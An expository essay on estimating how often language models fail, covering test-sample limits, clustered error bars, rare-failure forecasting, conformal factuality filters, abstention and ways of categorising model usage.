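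A strong prior needs evidence of its own, and a developer's record usually provides too little. Suppose a developer's first five products all met their targets. If we start by treating every success rate as equally plausible, the sixth still has a one in seven chance of missing its target. This calculation also assumes that the sixth product resembles the other five, which is doubtful for a new language model with new abilities.

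Butler and Finelli examine two apparent ways around the limit. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In an experiment they reanalyse, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the standard for aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

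The other is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes too, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it looks.

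Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars, using miles driven. Suppose, in round figures, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance, and the maker would have to leave the software unchanged the whole time.

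Language models have one advantage over cars in testing, because a provider can run thousands of tests at once. Looking back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the testing equipment and the oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) then become more important.

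A provider could run three million prompts through a language model and have another model judge the replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, which people could check. But nobody could check the other 2,997,000 replies for failures that the judge had missed. If the target is at most one failure per million replies, three or four missed failures are enough to invalidate the claim that the model meets it.

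Littlewood and Strigini also object to writers who attribute to them a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing is practical. For a chatbot whose answers need expert judges, the times in the table suggest a practical limit between one failure in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

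### Many answers from few users

Suppose a provider tests 2,000 answers, 20 to each of 100 users. A user who writes unclear questions, or works in a field the model handles badly, may account for many of the failures. The provider then learns less from 20 answers to one user than from 20 answers to different users.

The within-user correlation measures how similar outcomes for the same user are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes for different users, and 1 if each user's answers all succeed or all fail. If it is 0.2, each answer has 19 others from the same user, and each of those adds 0.2 of the answer's own variance to the total. The variance of the average is therefore $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$ times what it would be for independent answers, so the effective sample size is

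$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2000}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} \approx 417$$

This follows from the formula for clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language models. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a clustered one accounts for groups of related results. If 5% of the 2,000 answers are failures, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 4.0% to 6.0%, while the clustered formula gives 2.9% to 7.1%.

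Collecting more answers from the same 100 people would help only a little, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500. Collecting one answer from each of 2,000 people would give an effective sample size of 2,000.

If there are no failures, the provider can't estimate the correlation from the results, but it can be cautious and treat each user as a single test. If none of the 100 users saw a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would see at least one failure in 20 answers is about 3%. The failure rate per answer can't be higher than that share, so the same bound applies to it. The usual formula would have given a bound 20 times lower, at 0.15%.

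Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio in the previous column.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
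|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise result. The effect varies so much that testers have to measure it for each set of tests.

Repeated answers to one question form a group too. Repeating questions reduces the error from randomness in the replies, but not the error from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and further repeats can bring the total cut to at most two thirds.

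Testers who ignore grouping can't say they lacked methods to account for it. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that computes clustered standard errors for language model tests, and describes every method in the library as decades old.

### Error bars for small tests

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured average. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it usually makes the interval far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred.

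The problem is clearest when failures are rare. If a model passes all of 50 tests, the usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0 \times 1/50} = 0$, and so an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the tests had proved that the model never fails. The calculation for failure-free tests instead gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate.

If a model fails once in 50 trials, the usual interval for its failure rate runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. An exact method based on the binomial distribution gives 0.05% to 10.6%. A company that needed a failure rate below 6% could wrongly accept the model if it relied on the usual interval.

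Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives to the bell-shaped approximation, including Bayesian ones, that are also easy to compute. Even a large reliability test may need such methods, because the approximation is poor when there are only a few failures. For example, a test of 3,000 demands is large by the standards of most benchmarks, but the approximation is still poor if the test finds only two failures.

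### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate failure rates too low for a sample to measure directly by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. For each query, they estimate the chance that the model gives a bad reply, which they call the elicitation probability. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, its elicitation probability for that request is 0.1%. A tester who tried the request only once would probably see a refusal and record a success.

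They then examine how this probability rises among rarer and riskier queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, and the second number is three quarters of the first. The method assumes that the same ratio holds for every further factor of ten:

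| Share of queries at least this risky | Negative logarithm | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one named after Emil Gumbel.

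In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the versions of both models without assistant training.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

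In most of these tests, a "bad reply" meant one particular sentence or keyword, because the researchers could read its probability directly from the model. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method depends on the pattern continuing beyond the sample. Suppose the model always fails on a certain kind of query, and one query in 50,000 is of that kind. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, and the ten riskiest queries in it may show no sign of the problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to show the extreme cases, and they tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not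 be true if attackers adapt.

Even an accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewrites and found that small changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful reply. But estimates from many queries together predicted the risk on new ones well.

Another approach, importance sampling, tests the demands most likely to cause failures more often than they occur in real use, then adjusts the estimate to correct for this. Suppose one demand in 10,000 is difficult, and the model fails on 10% of difficult demands and never on others. Its failure probability is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 demands would probably contain no failures. Testers could instead run 1,000 tests, half of them on difficult demands, and see about 50 failures. Difficult demands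 are 5,000 times as common in these tests as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. With 50 failures, the estimate is 50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true failure probability.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this idea on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about four billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

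Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. Another ran the model on random inputs and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes just before it outputs a token. The method then split each record into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,000 records, this produces about four billion artificial ones, enough to contain some very rare combinations.

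Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches did better than random testing. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is practically impossible for some systems. The activation-based method needs no example of a failure, but it assumes that the two parts of each record are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching among a model's activations instead of its inputs, partly because text is hard to change in small steps.

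Wu and Hilton's experiments differ greatly from ordinary use. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike words in a sentence, and a failure consisted of a single token. Importance sampling also requires knowing the true frequency of each input tested, which the researchers knew because they had defined the distributions. Nobody knows how often each possible message to a chatbot occurs, but a provider can apply the same correction to broad kinds of request if it can tell from its logs how common each kind is.

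## Can each answer carry its own guarantee?

Testing a sample of real use gives one failure rate for a whole population of questions and doesn't change the answers. In conformal prediction, the operator chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method then widens, shortens or withholds outputs to meet it. Each answer can carry a label such as "90% likely to contain no false claim". But the 90% is an average over a population, so it can be much too high for some kinds of question.

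### Setting a threshold

Suppose a repair firm has a program that predicts how many minutes each job will take. The firm wants to quote customers a range that contains the true time for 90% of jobs. It can find the range as follows:

1. It takes 99 finished jobs that the program did not learn from, called the calibration set, and gives each one a score. Here the score is the size of the program's error in minutes.
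2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say this is 25 minutes.
3. When the program predicts 60 minutes for a new job, the firm quotes 35 to 85 minutes.

This works because of how the errors rank. The new job's error and the 99 old ones make 100 errors. If nothing distinguishes the new job from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than 25 minutes. With $n$ calibration cases and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

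$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

The program doesn't have to be accurate, though a bad one will produce wide ranges, and its errors don't have to follow a bell-shaped curve. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping any of the cases, old or new, would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent random draws from one operational profile meet this assumption, but a mix of summer and winter jobs probably doesn't, so a threshold set in the summer may fail in the winter.

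The smallest usable calibration set depends on the error allowance. At 10%, the firm needs at least nine jobs, because with eight the formula would use the ninth smallest score, and there are only eight scores. An allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999 jobs.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. Once the firm has fixed its threshold, the true share of jobs inside the range will be higher or lower than 90%. With 99 calibration cases, the standard deviation of that share is about three percentage points.

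### Removing doubtful claims

A prose answer can be made less specific, much as a numerical answer can be given a wider margin. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used this idea in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* to build a filter that deletes doubtful claims. A language model splits an answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score depends on how many of them support it.

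Suppose an answer in the calibration set makes five claims about a painter, with confidence scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, and people find that the claims scored 3 and 0 are false. For a new answer, nobody will know which claims are false, so the filter can only delete every claim up to some score. To remove the false claim scored 3, it also has to delete the true claim scored 2. This answer's calibration score is therefore 3, the highest score among its false claims.

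With 99 such answers and an allowance of 10%, the threshold is again the 90th smallest calibration score. The filter deletes a new answer's claims that score at or below this threshold, and a model joins the remaining claims into prose. There is at least a 90% chance that the filter deletes the new answer's highest-scoring false claim, in which case all the remaining claims are true.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. They checked every claim by hand, using Google, and counted unverifiable claims as false.

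| Questions | Answers fully correct before filtering | Gain from filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | about 55 points | about half |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | about 75% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | about 75% | about 15 points | about 10% |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching, but removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations. For a Colombian high jumper, it removed everything, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine.

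The tests used 25 answers for calibration and 25 for checking. Over 1,000 random splits, the share of correct answers matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. A company that calibrated once on 25 answers could miss its target by that much.

Deleting claims separately causes trouble when one depends on another, as in a mathematical argument. In one of the MATH examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of $i$, the square root of −1, and got one of them wrong. The filter deleted the wrong step and left a partial solution that the user could finish. But it could also delete a true step and keep the conclusion drawn from it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph of which claims follow from which, and requires the remaining claims to hold together as an argument. The paper reports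 that GPT models can draw adequate graphs, though *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

### What the user has left to read

Later experiments on models other than GPT-4 also removed much of the text. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions so that each had a 90% chance of containing no unsupported claim. On average, only 24% of the claims remained. A scoring method that combined four confidence measures raised this to 39%.

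Cherian and colleagues also let the probability vary. Their method picks a probability for each answer that should keep at least 70% of its claims, and reports that probability to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed shares of correct answers well. This is the closest anyone has come to an answer that carries its own reliability figure. But a patient who reads "63%" still has more than a one in three chance of reading something unsupported, and isn't told which sentence it is.

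In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that were given a reference text, and found that many answers became empty or uninformative at high targets. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose a filter exactly meets a 90% target on 100 answers but leaves 40 of them empty. The ten answers with false claims are then all among the other 60, so 17% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of non-empty answers and the error rate among those alone.

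They also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones made the share drop sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought it back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

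Like a test result, the guarantee also depends on the oracle that marks the calibration claims. The medical experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare claims with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. The 90% is therefore the chance that an answer agrees with those references, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Averages and categories

Suppose 90% of a service's questions are easy and 10% are hard. If 95% of the easy answers and 45% of the hard ones are free of false claims, the share of all answers free of false claims is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The service meets a 90% guarantee even though 55% of its answers to hard questions contain a false claim.

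Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right for 95% of patients overall, if they were right for enough of the older patients.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured how uneven this is for language models. They collected 300 answers in each of eight categories and set a target of 80% fully correct answers. The results for Gemma-3 12B, a small Google model, were:

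| Category | Correct with one threshold for all | Correct with a threshold per category |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.2% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 79.3% |
| Books | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.7% |
| Events | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| Artworks | 65.1% | 80.0% |

With a single threshold, 35% of the filtered answers about artworks still contained a false claim, although the operator had set a limit of 20%. Calibrating each category separately brought all eight close to that limit, but raised the share of artwork claims deleted from 81% to 88%. In every category, the filter deleted about 80% or more of claims, including most of the true ones. Its confidence scores were evidently poor at separating true claims from false ones, and a larger model with better scores might delete fewer claims.

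Reliability can also vary in ways that sorting questions by topic would miss. In an experiment with 8,516 biographies, Cherian and colleagues found that the reliability of filtered answers varied with how often the person's Wikipedia page was viewed. A method that accounted for page views kept reliability steady by deleting more from the biographies of obscure people.

### Why there is no guarantee for every question

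The parent with the syrup wants a 90% guarantee for the exact question about a 14-kilo child, not for medical questions in general. Barber and colleagues explain that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions, a result they credit to Vladimir Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. For a numerical prediction, any method that gave this guarantee for every possible distribution would have to produce ranges of infinite average length, and the equivalent for a text filter is to delete everything.

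This is the reference-class problem again. A question that practically never recurs has no results of its own, and the data can't confirm that similar questions are a good guide to it. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as a question that thousands of people type word for word, because an operator can collect enough results for each one. Assuming that reliability changes smoothly between similar inputs also helps, but that assumption is doubtful because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

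Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Then only 0.5% of all cases go wrong, and even if they all fall within one group that is a tenth of the population, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, because "every group" includes collections of unrelated cases that nobody would think to check.

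A guarantee can apply to a specific group of questions if that group is named in advance. If a hospital calibrates a filter on children's doses alone, the 90% applies to children's doses, though only on average within that category. Cherian and colleagues' method can cover several overlapping groups at once, so the syrup question could have valid guarantees as a medical question and as an arithmetic question. A guarantee for medical arithmetic specifically would require naming that group too.

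Each category needs its own calibration data. At about 100 checked answers per category, a service with 50 categories needs 5,000, and each answer may contain dozens of claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by training a small network to adjust the threshold to each prompt, without giving it the categories. With Gemma-3, the adjustment brought all eight categories to between 78% and 81%. But the method's theorem guarantees only the overall average, so an operator would need to test each category to know whether the adjustment worked there.

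### Declining to answer

Some answers have nothing to trim. If the filter deletes "7 millilitres" from the reply to the parent, nothing useful is left. The alternative is to give the whole answer or none of it, depending on the model's confidence. In this made-up example, a model receives 1,000 questions and would get 860 right if it answered them all:

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers withheld |
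|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 0 |
| Abstain below 50% confidence | 900 | 75 | 8.3% | 35 |
| Abstain below 80% | 750 | 30 | 4% | 140 |
| Abstain below 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 365 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. If it does five times as much, abstaining below 80% is best, with a total harm of 5 × 30 + 250 = 400. If it does 20 times as much, abstaining below 95% is best. If users count every abstention as a failure, the model should answer everything.

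This trade works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were random, abstaining on half of the questions would leave 14% of the remaining answers wrong.

Evidence suggests that the confidence models report is informative but often inaccurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and compared their stated confidence with their results using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

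A model's confidence estimates can be much less accurate at the edge of its abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to those it didn't. Letting the model pick the problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because it was likely to choose any problem whose difficulty it badly underestimated.

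Overconfidence of this kind is often easy to correct. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the operator can relabel them as 70%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports average gaps of 16 to 27 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Recalibration on a separate set of questions cut these gaps to about three points or less. Conformal filters don't need this correction, because they use only the order of the scores.

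Recognising that a question has no answer is also different from recognising a mistake. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models, none of them among the most capable, on a mix of answerable questions and questions with no supported answer. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the unanswerable questions, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. The best performer, Qwen3.5-9B, abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. It answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly, and on the rest it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

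Even the 92% may overstate the models' ability. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one 98% of the time, so the models may have been responding to the style of the questions. Rewording the instructions also changed one model's overall score by up to 16 points.

Recalibrating confidence has the same weakness as a single conformal threshold. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every question, and its questions are split equally between cooking and medicines. If it is right on 95% of the cooking questions and 65% of the medical ones, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But a user who asks only about medicines will get wrong answers 35% of the time, while the stated confidence implies 20%.

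## How could the uses of a language model be divided into categories?

A model with a low overall failure rate can still fail often on some groups of questions, so an assessor needs to test some groups separately. There is no standard list of categories. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose not to prescribe one because different people need different divisions. A model's vendor may want one figure for all uses, a programmer a figure for coding, and a Python developer a figure for Python.

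### What a useful category needs

A category has to meet several requirements before its failure rate is much use to anyone:

- People or software can recognise it from the request, before the model answers.
- The failure rate is fairly even inside it.
- Its requests are common enough, or its failures serious enough, to be worth testing.
- The assessor has a workable way to decide whether an answer is a failure.
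- Requests that fit no category go into an explicit residual category.

People can look up a category's failure rate before relying on an answer only if they can tell the category from the question. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested models that read a chemical's hazard statements from images of an official web page. They divided the chemicals into those with one statement and those with two or more. But the number of statements is part of the answer, so nobody could sort new requests this way. They acknowledge this and suggest using something visible in the request instead, such as the size of the molecule.

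If a model fails equally often on every kind of question in a category, the category's failure rate applies to all users, whatever mix of questions they ask. Suppose instead that a model fails on 1% of dose questions that give the child's weight in kilograms and 9% of those that give it in pounds. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 5%, but the rate would be 1% for a hospital that always uses kilograms and 9% for parents who always use pounds.

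The chemical tests show that a model's reliability can vary widely within a category. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small downloadable model, had ten runs on each of seven chemicals with two or more statements. It failed every time on three of the chemicals and never on the other four, so its overall failure rate of 43% (30 of 70 runs) doesn't describe its reliability on any of the seven.

The residual category stops an assessor from forcing odd requests into the nearest category or leaving them out without saying so. The assessor can test a random sample of these requests and publish a failure rate, though that rate probably won't apply to other users because the category mixes unrelated requests. The category's size also shows how much use the other categories cover. If 40% of requests are residual, the other categories cover only 60% of use.

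These requirements often conflict. The categories with the clearest failure criterion, such as arithmetic, may be a small part of what people ask, so insisting on clear criteria leaves more uses in the residual category. The most even categories would separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, but nobody can tell in advance which are which. The most serious failures may occur in categories too rare to appear in a random sample.

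### Finer categories need more tests

The sharpest conflict is between narrow categories and the number of tests. Suppose a provider can pay experts to judge 3,000 answers, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. If the model never fails, the provider can claim the following limits with 95% confidence in each category:

| Number of categories | Tests in each | Upper limit on the failure rate in each |
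|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |

The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic on how people use its model Claude, found over 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai. The ten most common made up 24% of the sample, so if an assessor tested only those ten, about three quarters of use would go untested. Testing 3,000 tasks separately would take about 75,000 hours of expert time, if each task needed 299 tests without a failure to support a 1% limit on its failure rate.

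In practice, testers use much smaller samples. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% for 30 prompts and 1.5% for 200.

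IMDA also estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per category. This seems to be a mistake, because at that failure rate 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing even one failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

An assessor may need fewer tests if results from one category also help estimate the failure probability in a related one. Tunctürk and colleagues do this with a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both had no failures in 20 runs on chemicals with a single hazard statement. But the upper end of the estimated failure probability was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen, because Qwen had failed much more often on the other chemicals.

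Sharing information between categories only makes sense if the categories are related. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, for example, share information between Python and C++ but treat coding and law as independent. If the assessor is wrong about which categories are related, good results in one can make another look safer than it is.

### Following what people do

One way to divide use is to look at what people already ask. Anthropic's system Clio does this without requiring staff to read the conversations, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain. It works as follows:

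1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the task, leaving out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard method called k-means groups the lists into clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
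4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few users, because they might identify someone.
5. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a further check removes any that contain private information.
6. The system groups the clusters into broader ones, so analysts can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort because they can change subject halfway. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

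In a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, which made up just over 10% of conversations. Several categories of writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. The sample excluded business customers.

Later studies used predefined categories. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, had software sort messages by topic. Empirical Economics of AI, a website that summarises research, gives the sample as about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The latest Economic Index, by Anthropic (2026), sorts conversations by their main output, using more than 30 types. It came out in June and covers a period that includes April and May 2026. These were the largest categories in the two studies:

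| Study | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, by topic | Practical guidance | about 29% |
| ChatGPT, by topic | Seeking information | about 24% |
| ChatGPT, by topic | Writing | about 25% |
| Claude, by output | Explanations | 17% |
| Claude, by output | Documents and reports | 15% |
| Claude, by output | Guidance | 11% |

The first two ChatGPT figures come from a summary by the United Nations University (UNU), and the third is the result of subtracting them from 78%, the combined share of the three topics. The Claude figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, but not the programming tool Claude Code. About 7% of the conversations covered produced no identifiable output.

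The studies count different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A 20-message tutoring session has more weight in a study that counts messages than in one that counts conversations. "Guidance" is a topic in one study and a type of output in the other. The users also differ. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of the Claude conversations, even with Claude Code excluded, while programming was a small share of ChatGPT use. Tamkin and colleagues found similar differences between public collections of conversations. One had many requests for image-generation prompts, and another had many attempts to test the models' limits.

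An assessor can use such studies to decide which categories are common enough to test, but the categories are often too broad for a reliability claim. "Practical guidance", for example, includes tutoring, workout plans and ideas for a hobby, and there is no reason to expect a model to fail equally often on all of them.

Clio's finer clusters may also miss rare uses. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who has taken an overdose, a sample of a million conversations contains about ten such cases. Clio may discard a cluster that small or merge it into a larger one about mental health. Because Clio describes a task after reading the whole conversation, an assessor would also have to check that the opening message is enough to identify the category.

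Clustering a new sample can also move the boundaries between categories, so failure rates from different months may not be comparable. Fixed questions avoid this problem as long as the model that answers them doesn't change. For example, "Does the user ask for a medicine dose?" would define the same category each month. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude answer the same researcher-written questions about every conversation in a sample, and counted the answers to the multiple-choice ones.

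### Following what a task requires

Uses could be divided by what they require of the model rather than by subject, since two legal questions can differ greatly in difficulty, while an easy legal question may be about as safe to ask as an easy history question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in this way. Its 18 scales, called ADeLe, cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, knowledge of several broad fields, and features such as how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or higher, with written criteria for the levels.

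The researchers had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. They then compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it has about an even chance of success. For example, if a model usually succeeds on level 3 questions about numbers and usually fails on level 4 ones, its ability on that scale is between 3 and 4.

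To predict whether a model would succeed on a new question, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the 18 ratings of earlier questions and the model's results on them. The program does not use the model's answer to the new question. They found that its predictions were better than those of programs that worked from the question's text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

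An accuracy of 88% in predicting whether a model will succeed is less impressive if the model rarely fails. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a program that always predicts success will be 80% accurate but identify no failures. An assessor would want to know how well the predictions separate risky questions from safe ones. For example, a program might put 9,000 questions in a low-risk group, where the model fails on 1%, and 1,000 in a high-risk group, where it fails on 30%. This division would be very useful, even though "success" would still be the best prediction for every question.

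These groups meet two of the requirements that conflict in other schemes. The assessor can sort a question before the model answers it, and each group contains questions with similar predicted failure rates. But the assessor still has to test the groups, because a prediction learned from benchmark questions may be wrong for real requests. Newer models also fail less often on the benchmarks, so there are fewer failures to learn from. The scales don't measure the consequences of a wrong answer, so a question about a drug dose may be in the same group as a quiz question.

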